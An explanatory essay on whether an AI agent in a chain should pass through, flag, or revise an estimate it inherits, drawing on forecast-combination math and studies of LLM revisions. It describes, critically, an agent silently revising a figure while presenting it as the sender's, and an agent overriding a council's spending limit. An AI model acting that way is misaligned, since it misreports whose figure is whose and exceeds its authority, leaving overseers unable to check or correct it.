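# When an AI agent should revise an estimate it is handed and when it should pass it on

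## Handing an estimate along a chain of agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually one that runs on a large language model (LLM), that carries out a task in several steps with some freedom in how it does so. Agents increasingly work in chains. For example, one gathers figures, another turns them into a budget, and a third writes the report. People may also work at any point in the chain. Most agents in a chain use material that someone else produced, and sooner or later one of them receives a figure that looks wrong to it.

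*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, and either party can be a human or an AI. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adapts an older version of this arrangement, from contract law, to AI agents. A delegator assigns a duty to a delegate, who performs it for an obligee, the party with a right to the performance. The delegate may hand parts of the duty to another delegate, forming a delegation chain.

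The *sender* hands over a figure and the *receiver* gets it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for AI agents that exchange messages. One transfer is a *handoff*. An *inherited estimate* is a figure, forecast, plan or judgment that an agent receives and has to use or forward. "Upstream" means earlier in the chain and "downstream" means later. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf everyone in the chain works and who relies on the result. Economists use the word in the principal-agent problem, in which the agent's motives differ from those of the person who delegated the task. This section does not assume such a conflict, because an agent with no aim of its own can still make a figure worse before passing it on.

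Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge that needs repair and estimates the cost at 4.0 million. Her estimates of this kind are typically off by 0.5 million. She sends the figure to a budgeting agent, an AI system that assembles a town council's annual budget. The agent's own guess would be 5.0 million, and its guesses are typically off by 1.0 million. The budgeting agent sends the budget to a report-writing agent, which turns it into the document that the councillors read. The council is the principal. The budgeting agent is the engineer's receiver and the report-writing agent's sender.

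Suppose also that the report-writing agent sees only what the budgeting agent sends. Designers build chains like this. In the pipelines that *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines, each agent gets its predecessor's text without source documents or confidence scores. If the budgeting agent writes 5.0 million, nobody further down the chain can tell that an engineer wrote 4.0 million.

### Records, estimates and plans

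Suppose the budgeting agent receives three numbers in one message: the 38,400 invoiced for a completed inspection, the estimated 4.0 million cost of the repair, and the 4.2 million limit the council has voted to put on spending for the repair this year. The numbers look much alike, but a good reason to change one may have no bearing on the others.

The invoice total is a record. A document holds the correct value, so the reason to change the figure is that it differs from the document. The budgeting agent may have good evidence that inspections usually cost more than 38,400, but that evidence doesn't justify changing the total, though it may justify checking the invoice again. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes an error in a record of this type, where a company's cost of goods sold enters the chain as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Anyone with the accounts can quickly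 find the correct figure, but an agent without them can at most notice that the number looks odd.

The cost of a future repair cannot be looked up in a document, but an agent can use evidence to improve the estimate of 4.0 million. That evidence may be quite general, such as a rise in steel prices since the inspection or a history of overruns on similar bridges. Accountants have to separate such changes from corrections of errors. *International Accounting Standard 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, from the International Accounting Standards Board, lets a company change an estimate when circumstances change or new information comes in, and does not count this as correcting an error. An error is a failure to use, or a misuse of, reliable information that was available at the time, and includes arithmetic mistakes. Companies cannot use hindsight when they correct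 an error. For example, a company that corrects an old liability for its employees' sick leave must disregard an unusually bad influenza season that came later.

The standard governs a company's own figures, but the distinction also applies to inherited ones. If the bridge costs 4.6 million, that alone does not show that the engineer made an error, but adding up a column wrongly is an error even if the bridge costs exactly the 4.0 million she estimated.

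The council's limit of 4.2 million is a decision, not a prediction. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online forecasting textbook, warns that businesses often confuse the three. A forecast predicts the future as accurately as the available information allows, a goal is what somebody would like to happen, and planning is working out which actions would make the forecast match the goal. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the underlying difference with an example that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, but a shopper who finds margarine in the basket when her list says butter should change the basket.

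The engineer's estimate is like the detective's list, and the council's limit is like the shopper's. A forecast of 5.0 million gives the budgeting agent good reason to warn the council that its limit of 4.2 million may not hold. However good the forecast is, the agent has no authority to change the limit to match it. The agent would also be wrong to lower the estimate until it fits under the limit, because the council expects a prediction rather than a hoped-for figure.

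In practice, an estimate often combines a forecast with a decision about how much risk to carry. If the engineer's 4.0 million includes a reserve she added deliberately, an agent that removes the reserve as an error overrules her decision, and may not recognise that she made one.

### What a receiver can do with the figure

The budgeting agent has four options. It can *pass through* the estimate, sending the report-writing agent only the 4.0 million figure. It can *flag* the estimate, sending 4.0 million with a note that similar repairs have cost more than estimated. It can *revise openly*, sending 4.6 million with the engineer's original figure and the reason for the change. Or it can *revise silently*, sending 4.6 million as if that were the figure it received.

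An agent that passes on an estimate without checking it can spread an error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases where an agent accepts a faulty output as valid input and builds on it. Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains in which each agent becomes an "unthinking router", complying with anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. They want agents that can stop and challenge the delegator, or ask a human to verify. *AgentAsk* (2025) similarly argues for asking at the handoff, where a request to verify one value can keep an error from spreading into later work. Sending a question back up the chain suits cases where the receiver doubts the estimate but has no better number.

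*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) gives AI reviewers a comparable set of options: retain, replace or escalate. It does not specify whether later readers can see that a figure was replaced, which matters in a chain. If the revision is open, the report-writing agent can still go back to 4.0 million should the reason for the change turn out to be poor. A silent revision removes that option, even when the new figure is better. By contrast, the accounting standard requires companies to disclose the nature and amount of a change in their own estimates that affects the accounts.

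But an agent can announce a change without having a good reason for it. A *warranted revision* is a change within the receiver's task that rests on information the sender lacked or on an error the receiver can identify. An unrequested change that rests on neither is an *ownership edit*, whatever caused it.

Silent revision can also make a report of someone else's estimate false. "The engineer estimates 4.0 million" reports the engineer's estimate, while "the repair will cost about 4.0 million" gives the speaker's own. A speaker can sincerely make the report while believing something else. In one of the scenarios in *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Robin has to read her notes aloud, and she isn't lying when she does, even though she has looked for herself and believes the opposite. But if the budgeting agent changes the figure and the council then reads "the engineer estimates 4.6 million",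 that sentence is false no matter what the bridge ends up costing.

Language models sometimes confuse reporting what someone believes with judging whether it is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. When X was false and the verb was one like "believe" or "think", the models answered correctly only 48.3% of the time, often because they answered whether X was true instead. Telling them not to fact-check raised the figure to 80.7%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The test used single-turn questions and left out closed frontier models, so the percentages may not apply to a current budgeting agent. Explicit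 instructions will probably still help, so whoever sets up the handoff should specify whether the receiver is to relay the sender's figure, supply its own, or give both and label whose is whose.

### Repair and corruption

When an answer is either right or wrong, each handoff has one of four outcomes. Ali calls the two that matter most *repair*, which turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *corruption*, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. The numbers in the table come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 1,319 school mathematics problems and then reconsidered each answer.

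| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | preserved: 186 | corruption: 44 |
| **Wrong before** | repair: 381 | persisting error: 708 |

The model was revising its own work and had no new information, so there was no sender, but the bookkeeping is the same. Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. Anyone who saw only that gain would miss the 44 correct answers that the model destroyed, which is 19.1% of the 230 it had right to begin with. Call this share the corruption rate *c*. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that became right, here 381 of 1,089, or 35.0%. If *a* is the share of answers that were right beforehand, then

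change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ac*.

Whether revising helps depends on the starting accuracy *a*, so the same habit of revising can improve a weak sender's answers but make a strong sender's worse. Zhang also reports results for Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. Its repair rate was again 35.0% and its corruption rate only 5.4%, so by both measures it revised at least as well as the smaller model. Yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Because 89% of the answers were right at the start, it had few errors to repair and many correct answers to corrupt, and it made 122 repairs and 159 corruptions.

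### Scoring estimates and probabilities

The engineer's 4.0 million will almost certainly be wrong to some degree, and so will any figure that replaces it. The error in such estimates is usually measured by *squared error*, the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome. If the repair comes to 4.3 million, the engineer's squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 and that of the agent's guess is 0.7² = 0.49. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 1.0 million counts as much as four misses of 0.5 million. The average over many estimates is the mean squared error, and the "typical error" in the bridge example is its square root. The engineer's mean squared error is therefore 0.5² = 0.25 and the agent's is 1.0² = 1.00, four times as large.

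In this looser sense, a revision repairs an estimate when it lowers the squared error and corrupts it when it raises the error. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether revising an estimate or passing it on is the better habit. If the agent's and the engineer's errors are independent and each follows a bell curve around zero, the agent's guess will land closer to the true cost about three times in ten, even though the engineer is clearly the better estimator. A budgeting agent that always replaced her figure would therefore have a fair number of apparent successes.

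The *Brier score* applies the same idea to probabilities. It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If the engineer gives an 80% chance that the work will finish before winter, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when it does and 0.8² = 0.64 when it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

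The score also rewards candour. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The last term is the price of moving away from a correct probability. If 80% is correct, a receiver that shades it to 70% adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so a small groundless change is hard to notice in the results of any one forecast.

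### Three questions about the bridge

The budgeting agent's guess is less reliable than the engineer's estimate, but it may still reflect something she missed. When should the agent revise her estimate of 4.0 million, and by how much?

If the report gives 4.6 million, the councillors cannot tell from the number alone whether an agent changed the estimate because steel prices jumped or for no reason. They, or whoever runs the chain, need a way to detect unjustified changes.

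A *deference norm* is a rule for how far a receiver should let the sender's estimate stand against its own view. A strict norm would forbid most changes, which keeps the receiver from spoiling good figures but also leaves the sender's mistakes in place. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated a single handoff by holding the receiver's evidence fixed and showing or hiding the upstream message. Messages often helped where the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. But of 2,667 questions that the five receiving models could answer correctly on their own, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong when shown the message, and in the worst pairing of model and test the share was 32%. Choosing a deference norm therefore means weighing the errors it lets through against the correct work it protects.

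## When a change makes the estimate more accurate

The budgeting agent should first consider whether changing the engineer's estimate of 4.0 million is likely to make it more accurate, because there is little reason to make a change that usually makes the figure worse. The decision also depends on the agent's authority and on what the council needs to know.

A receiver has *epistemic warrant* for a change when it holds information that corrects the sender's errors, so that the change tends to raise figures that are too low and lower figures that are too high. To be warranted overall, the change must also fall within the receiver's task. A receiver can have epistemic warrant even if it is the worse estimator. An agent that guesses repair costs badly can still notice that the engineer who sent the estimate added up a column wrongly. If it knows that her past estimates came in 10% below the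 final bill, it can correct for that without estimating the cost itself. An agent that guesses about as well as she does, from the same inspection report and price list, may have almost nothing to add.

In a harder case, the agent has only its own, less reliable guess of 5.0 million. It has found no mistake in the estimate it was handed and knows of no bias.

### What a worse guess is worth

The agent can also send a blend of the two figures, with weight *w* on its own guess and 1 − *w* on the engineer's estimate. Bates and Granger (1969) blended two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the blend can have a lower mean squared error than either original. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and D. J. Reid with the first general analytical model for combining forecasts optimally.

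Call the engineer's typical error *S* and the agent's *R*, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if her error gives no hint about the agent's, and 1 if the two errors always move together. Assume that neither party is systematically too high or too low. The error of the blend is then the same blend of the two errors, and its mean squared error is

(1 − *w*)²*S*² + *w*²*R*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*SR*.

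This is lowest when

*w* = (*S*² − ρ*SR*) / (*S*² + *R*² − 2ρ*SR*).

In the bridge example, *S* is 0.5 and *R* is 1.0. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the agent's guess is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the blend is 4.2 million, which matches the council's spending limit only by coincidence. Blending lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.20, a reduction of a fifth, even though the agent's guess alone has four times the mean squared error of the engineer's estimate.

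The agent can easily adjust the figure too much, though. The error falls as *w* grows to 0.2, then rises at the same rate and returns to its starting value at 0.4, so any weight above 0.4 is worse than passing the figure through. Even splitting the difference at 4.5 million raises the mean squared error to 0.31, and replacing her figure outright raises it to 1.00.

Correlation shrinks the room for improvement:

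| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the agent's guess | Blended figure (millions) | Mean squared error | Weights that beat passing through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 0.200 | 0 to 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 4.125 | 0.234 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.250 | none |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 3.67 | 0.200 | −0.67 to 0 |

The best weight reaches zero when the correlation equals *S*/*R*, the ratio of the error sizes, which is 0.5 here. This happens if the agent starts from the engineer's figure and adds random noise. Its guess then contains her whole error plus the noise, and no information that could correct her figure.

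At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for the agent's guess is negative. The guess tends to exaggerate her error, so a guess above her figure suggests that her figure is too high. Few people would want an agent to act on that reasoning without a long record to support it, but it shows that disagreement alone doesn't determine which way to revise her figure.

A revision that seems sensible can also make the estimate less accurate if the agent is wrong about the correlation between the errors. If the agent assumes the errors are independent and uses a weight of 0.2, but the true correlation is 0.5, the mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

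### Language models beside better forecasters

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested whether language models can improve an existing forecast that is more accurate than their own. They distinguish two quantities. *Replacement advantage* is how much the Brier score would improve if the model's forecast replaced the existing one. *Combination value* is the largest improvement from moving the existing forecast some fraction of the way towards the model's forecast, or away from it. Replacement advantage can be negative while combination value is positive, as in the bridge example with independent errors.

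Let *e* be the error of the existing forecast and *d* the disagreement, which is the model's forecast minus the existing one. Write *M* for the average of *d* × *e* and *A* for the average of *d*². Moving a fraction λ of the way towards the model's forecast changes the mean squared error by 2λ*M* + λ²*A*. The best fraction is −*M*/*A*, which lowers the mean squared error by *M*²/*A*. For the bridge with independent errors, *M* is −0.25 and *A* is 1.25, which gives the weight of 0.2 and the gain of 0.05 found above.

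This is the definition of epistemic warrant in mathematical form. If *M* is negative, the model's estimate tends to be below forecasts that are too high and above forecasts that are too low, so moving a forecast towards it helps. If *M* is zero, the model's disagreement with a forecast can't be used to correct it, however large the disagreement is.

Tiwari and colleagues collected 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and existing forecasts. The forecasts came from prediction markets, where people bet on events, from crowds of human forecasters, and from standard statistical models. Four open-weight models also answered each question: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The models saw the question, the date and the rules for deciding the outcome, but not the existing forecast, and they could not search for information.

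The combining method learned a set of weights for each source from resolved questions, moved them towards an overall average where a source had little history, and recalibrated the result. The best model on its own had a Brier score of 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse than the 0.0757 of the recalibrated external forecast, so replacing that forecast with any model's would have reduced accuracy. The combination still scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% over the external forecast (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The absolute gain of 0.0025 is small, roughly what a forecaster loses by stating a probability five points away from the correct one.

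The gain also varied by source. It was clear for the Manifold prediction market and for both human crowds, but on Polymarket, a larger real-money market, it was only 0.0004 and its interval included zero. The same pattern appeared when the researchers ranked 4,454 market and crowd questions by how many people took part or how much they traded. The combined weight on the four models averaged 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation, then fell to 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03 as participation rose. If a market gives 70% and the models give 55%, a weight of 0.20 moves the forecast to 67% before recalibration, while a weight of 0.03 moves it only to about 69.6%. A busy market's forecast may already reflect most of the information a model has, but the researchers did not assign participation at random, so something else about those questions could explain the pattern.

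In the main experiment, the models answered without seeing the existing forecast, but a receiver in a chain normally sees the sender's figure first. When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast, the combination value fell by 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, and the average gap between the two forecasts shrank from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The models' own Brier scores improved from 0.102 to 0.098, so anyone who measured only the models' accuracy would conclude that showing them the forecast helped. Imitation is the obvious explanation, although the experiment doesn't prove it. A designer who wants the receiver's independent view should probably collect it before showing the inherited estimate.

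Tiwari and colleagues also checked which signals predict that a model will beat the existing forecast on a given question. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a question the model won above one it lost, so 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50. Asking a model directly whether its forecast would beat the existing one scored 0.59, and a predictor fitted to earlier wins and losses scored 0.68. An agent's confidence in its 5.0 million therefore gives the council little reason to believe that figure, and a record of past bridge estimates would be better evidence.

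The whole study calls for some caution. The researchers set aside 1,173 later questions as a final check. The gain there was 0.0023, close to the main result, but its interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. They estimate that a reliable test would have needed about 1,800 separate events, and they had 947. Each forecast in the main result used only weights learned from earlier outcomes, so the result is not simply a fit to known answers. But the models answered after the events had taken place, so some leakage is possible even though their training data nominally ended at least a month before each question's date. All four models are also well behind the current frontier. A stronger model with access to search might deserve more weight, or it might only repeat information already reflected in the market.

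### Models that make the same mistakes

If correlated errors take away the value of a second opinion, a method for combining estimates should favour models whose errors differ from those of the others, not simply the most accurate models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, looked for this pattern in forecasts from 15 language models. He trained a logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, on 160 prediction-market questions and tested it on 94 later ones. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and at −0.08 with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights.

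That fits the theory, but with only fifteen models, 0.48 is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The learned combination had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for the plain average of the models. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so some of the improvement may come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The models were also far less accurate than the market. Even when Douven took the market's price from the date a model's training data ended, the model's Brier score was on average about twice the market's.

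*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which groups of three models answered 202 forecasting questions. Each model made a forecast, read the whole group's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised its own forecast. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one of those models. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does (lower is again better).

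When the three different models all had the same background information, reviewing improved the log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4% (*p* = 0.017). The gain was similar when each model had different information, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. Groups of identical models scored slightly worse after reviewing in both conditions, by amounts that could be chance. The positive result is also fragile, because it was one of four tests and a standard correction for four tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0125.

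Schneider and Schramm had expected the models to benefit from pooling facts that only one of them held, but the facts did not improve the models' forecasts even before the discussion. The summaries may have left out whatever was useful. A receiver can have text that the sender never saw and still have nothing that corrects the sender's error.

A second copy of the same model is a poor choice of reviewer for a designer who wants a more accurate number. Whether it is as accurate as the first copy or less accurate, it is likely to be wrong in the same places.

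### Adjusting statistical forecasts

Businesses often forecast sales or traffic with a statistical model and then let somebody adjust the result. Human planners have done this job for decades, and language models are starting to take it over. The adjuster usually has information that is missing from the statistical model, such as the date of a promotion, so revision ought to have a good chance of making the forecast more accurate.

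*Beyond Numerical Time Series* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's revisions generally did not make forecasts more accurate in an experiment on 14 datasets. Chronos2, a model trained to continue series of numbers, made the forecasts. Qwen3.6, an open-weight language model, could then revise them using news, events, holidays and other context. It was instructed to change a forecast only on clear evidence about the dates in question, and to keep its changes small. The error fell by 6.0% on one dataset, moved by less than 1% on six, and rose by between 5.8% and 132.6% on the other seven.

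Qwen3.6 forecast very badly on its own, with an average scaled error more than ten times that of Chronos2. If we treat those averages as rough error sizes, the formula above gives its unaided guess a weight below 1%, even with independent errors. Revision lowered the error on only three datasets, the same three on which Chronos2 did worse than repeating the previous season's values. Three datasets are a small sample, and two of the improvements were negligible, but the pattern resembles the one in thin markets, where model forecasts had larger weights.

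The context contained useful information, but Qwen3.6 failed to turn it into good corrections. Chen and colleagues also tested four forecasting models trained to use the context, and all four were more accurate with it.

Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, got much better results from what looks like the same procedure. Their language models also used text to correct existing forecasts, and accuracy improved by up to 50%. The difference probably comes from their benchmark, whose 71 tasks were designed so that nobody could forecast well without reading the text. In one task, a series contains zeros caused by maintenance, which the forecaster has to know to ignore. The text in these tasks always gives the language model decisive information that the numerical model lacks. With ordinary data, the language model often has no such information, but if it is searching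 for a reason to adjust the forecast, it can still find one.

Even when a model has decisive information, it may not use it correctly in its forecast. In a separate experiment, Ashok and colleagues asked models to explain how the text should affect a forecast before making it. Models often explained this correctly, but the text then failed to improve their forecasts by the 50% the test required. The researchers call this the "Execution Gap". It was common in small models and persisted in frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5.2. A sound reason for a revision therefore does not show that the new figure is right, and somebody still has to check that the size of the change follows from the reason.

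One way to narrow the gap is to make the agent derive the change from data. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such a system at the travel company Trip.com. TimesFM, another numerical forecasting model, predicts ticket sales. An agent may edit a copy of the forecast but not the original, and it must log its evidence and confidence for each edit. Before the Spring Festival of 2026, the agent looked up the holiday, whose date moves with the lunar calendar. It found that sales had dropped sharply during the 2025 festival and replaced the forecast for the holiday with the 2025 pattern. The edited forecast's average error over the holiday was 88.2% lower than TimesFM's and 80.0% lower than that of Prophet, a statistical model that had the holiday dates.

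This is a very clear case of epistemic warrant. The agent only needed to know that a particular week would differ from the weeks before it, which takes no general talent for forecasting sales. But the evidence comes from case studies of a single domestic air route, reported by the system's developers. Over a longer period of 126 days, the revised forecast beat TimesFM but had about the same average absolute error as Prophet (185.7 against 182.9).

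More capable agents can also make poor revisions. In *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents with access to statistical tools and background information forecast real data, and could revise their forecasts before submitting one. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, revised its forecast in 19 of 48 tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 9. Most revisions helped, but in 4 of Astra's 19 cases and 3 of DeepSeek's 9, the agent submitted a revision that was worse than its first forecast. These agents were revising their own work, so the results may not apply to inherited estimates.

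Pan and colleagues also found that 12 of 15 models looked for new evidence after their first forecast in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. DeepSeek did so in one task involving requests to New York City's 311 service line. Its first forecast did not fit recent demand, so it checked the calendar and the weather. It adjusted the forecast for a difference between weekdays and weekends, but not for rainfall, because it found only a weak link with demand. The error fell by 9.6%.

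A receiver may also recognize that a forecast is bad without being able to improve it. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models plots of past data with a forecast attached and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. When half of the forecasts were deliberately distorted, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.88, against 0.97 for a human expert. F1 combines the share of bad forecasts a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The newer Claude 4 models scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

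Real forecasts for 1,000 retail products were harder to judge. At first the models labeled most of them unreasonable, so the researchers told the models to flag only obvious errors. Even then, the share flagged ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to almost 40% for Claude 4 Opus. Still, the median error of the flagged forecasts was 17% to 74% higher than that of the others, depending on the model. These models are all old now, and current ones may flag at quite different rates.

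Such a critic knows that *e* in the earlier formula is probably large but may not know its sign, so it has reason to flag the estimate but not to change it.

### "I am less accurate, so I should not revise"

The budgeting agent is often right to pass on the engineer's 4.0 million unchanged, but the fact that its own estimates are less accurate than hers is not enough to justify doing so. Moving a figure towards a less accurate estimate does not always make the figure less accurate.

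The first premise, that the agent is less accurate than the person who gave it the estimate, needs evidence about both of them on the same kind of estimate. An overall average can hide differences between situations. The models in the study by Tiwari and colleagues were worse than the external forecasts overall, but how much they could add differed greatly between a busy market and a quiet one. The agent can't settle the question from its own confidence either. If nobody has kept a record of both parties' estimates, the premise is a guess, though a reasonable one when the person is an engineer who inspected the bridge.

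The second premise is false as stated. It holds when the agent replaces her figure or gives its own guess more than the break-even weight, but if the errors are independent, a small step towards a worse guess improves the figure. The premise also holds when the choice is all or nothing. If the engineer has named one of two contractors and the agent prefers the other, the agent cannot average the two, so the document should normally name the better judge's choice.

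A better objection is that the agent doesn't know the correlation, but uncertainty alone does not make the best weight zero. For any fixed weight, the expected error depends only on the average correlation the agent expects. If 0 and 0.5 seem equally likely, the agent should act as if the correlation were 0.25, which means a weight of 0.125 and a figure of 4.125 million. The mean squared error then falls from 0.25 to 0.234, about 6%. This gain is small enough that a modest drawback, such as confusion over whose estimate the council is reading, could outweigh it.

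The argument also leaves out mistakes the agent can identify. If the engineer added up a column wrongly, whether the agent's correction makes the estimate more accurate depends on how reliably it checks sums, not on its record on bridge costs.

The converse argument, "I am more accurate, so I should revise", is sounder. If the agent's typical error is smaller than the sender's, the ratio *S*/*R* is above 1 and so higher than any possible correlation. Giving the agent's view some weight therefore always lowers the expected error, as long as the error sizes are right and neither party is biased.

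An agent whose own guess is more accurate than the figure it is handed should usually combine the two rather than replace the figure. Suppose the error sizes in the bridge example are swapped, so that the agent is typically off by 0.5 million and the engineer by 1.0 million. If their errors are independent, the agent should give its own guess a weight of 0.8. Replacing her estimate would reduce the mean squared error from 1.00 to 0.25, but blending the two would reduce it to 0.20. The agent should discard her estimate entirely only if the correlation between their errors is exactly 0.5, because her figure is then the agent's own guess plus noise.

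The premise also has to be true of the bridge in question. An agent could be more accurate than the engineer across a hundred bridges because she based most of her estimates on photographs. If she has inspected this one in person, the agent's average record is weak evidence about whose estimate is closer.

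## How much weight the sender's view deserves and how much models give it

The best weight for the engineer's figure depends on the size of both parties' errors and the correlation between them. The budgeting agent will often know neither, so it needs a general policy for dealing with a sender who probably knows more than it does. Philosophers who have studied this problem for laypeople and experts disagree mainly about what a layperson should do with their own reasons once an expert has given a view.

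### Letting the expert's judgment replace one's own

On the *pre-emption* view, an expert's judgment replaces the receiver's own reasons. The idea comes from Joseph Raz, who argued in his work on political authority that people sometimes act better on the reasons they have if they follow an authority's directive instead of weighing it against everything else. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends this to belief. The fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" and is not simply added to them. On this view, if the engineer is an authority on bridge costs, the budgeting agent should accept 4.0 million because she does, and stop counting its own grounds for 5.0 million.

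The best argument for this view is that if an adviser has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own reasons risks lowering your accuracy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) makes this argument for people who consult AI systems, but it applies equally to an AI system that consults a person.

Suppose the engineer is right 90% of the time about whether a bridge needs to close, the agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of all bridges, made up of 27% where she is right and 7% where the agent is. An agent that always sides with her is right 90% of the time, and overruling her lowers that rate unless the agent can pick out cases where she is more likely to be wrong than right. The argument is weaker for numerical estimates, because moving her estimate slightly towards a worse but independent one can make it more accurate.

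The argument also depends on track records identifying the better judge. Huang tested this in *Track Records* with a computational model whose agents could see everyone's record perfectly. Under plausible conditions, choosing whom to believe by track record still reduced overall accuracy and kept the community from finding its real experts.

A common objection to pre-emption is that it throws away relevant facts that a layperson may know and the expert overlooked. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that the view has especially bad results when the two parties already agree. Suppose the budgeting agent works out the cost from the drawings and also gets 4.0 million. If her judgment replaces that calculation, the council never learns that two separate calculations agreed, and the agent has no grounds left for the figure if she withdraws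 her estimate.

Some defenders therefore limit the view. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a version in which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

### Weighing it with everything else

On the *total-evidence* view, the expert's judgment is a strong reason that the receiver weighs together with its other reasons. The best argument for this view is that it lets the receiver use all its evidence. If the budgeting agent knows that steel prices jumped after the inspection, it can use both that fact and the engineer's estimate.

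Lange defends a version of this view for AI advisers. The user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the adviser's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has an independent reason that the adviser plausibly did not consider. In practice this comes close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions, so the two camps may disagree more about the reasons than about what a receiver should do.

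Weighing is difficult because the receiver has to know how good its own reasons are and whether the expert has already used them. If the engineer already allowed for the rise in steel prices, an agent that adds its own allowance counts the rise twice. A receiver that looks for something the expert may have missed can nearly always find it, and pre-emption at least stops that search.

### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

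*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring that any decision you face be based on her opinions rather than your own.

The principle that captures this preference is *Total Trust*. Write *X* for an unknown quantity such as the repair cost, *P*(*X*) for the expert's estimate of it, and π for the receiver's own expectations. The receiver totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

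π(*X* | *P*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

So if the budgeting agent learned only that the engineer's estimate was at least 4.5 million, it would expect the repair to cost at least 4.5 million. The condition covers every quantity, including the negative of the cost, so if the agent learned only that her estimate was at most 4.5 million, it would expect the repair to cost at most 4.5 million.

Dorst and colleagues proved that Total Trust holds exactly when the receiver expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a more direct proof using bets. To illustrate the idea with a single figure, suppose a contractor offers to do the repair for a fixed price *t*. The council should accept if it expects the repair to cost more than *t* otherwise. A bad estimate can lead it to accept when the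 repair would have cost less, or to refuse when it would have cost more. Either way, it loses the difference between *t* and the true cost. Adding up these losses over all possible prices gives half the squared error. Giving some prices more weight than others produces other measures of accuracy.

The engineer's losses and the agent's losses differ only at prices where one would accept and the other would refuse. Under Total Trust, the agent expects her choice to be at least as good as its own at all those prices, so it expects her total loss to be no larger than its own. If the condition fails at some price, the agent will expect its own loss to be smaller under a measure that puts nearly all its weight around that price.

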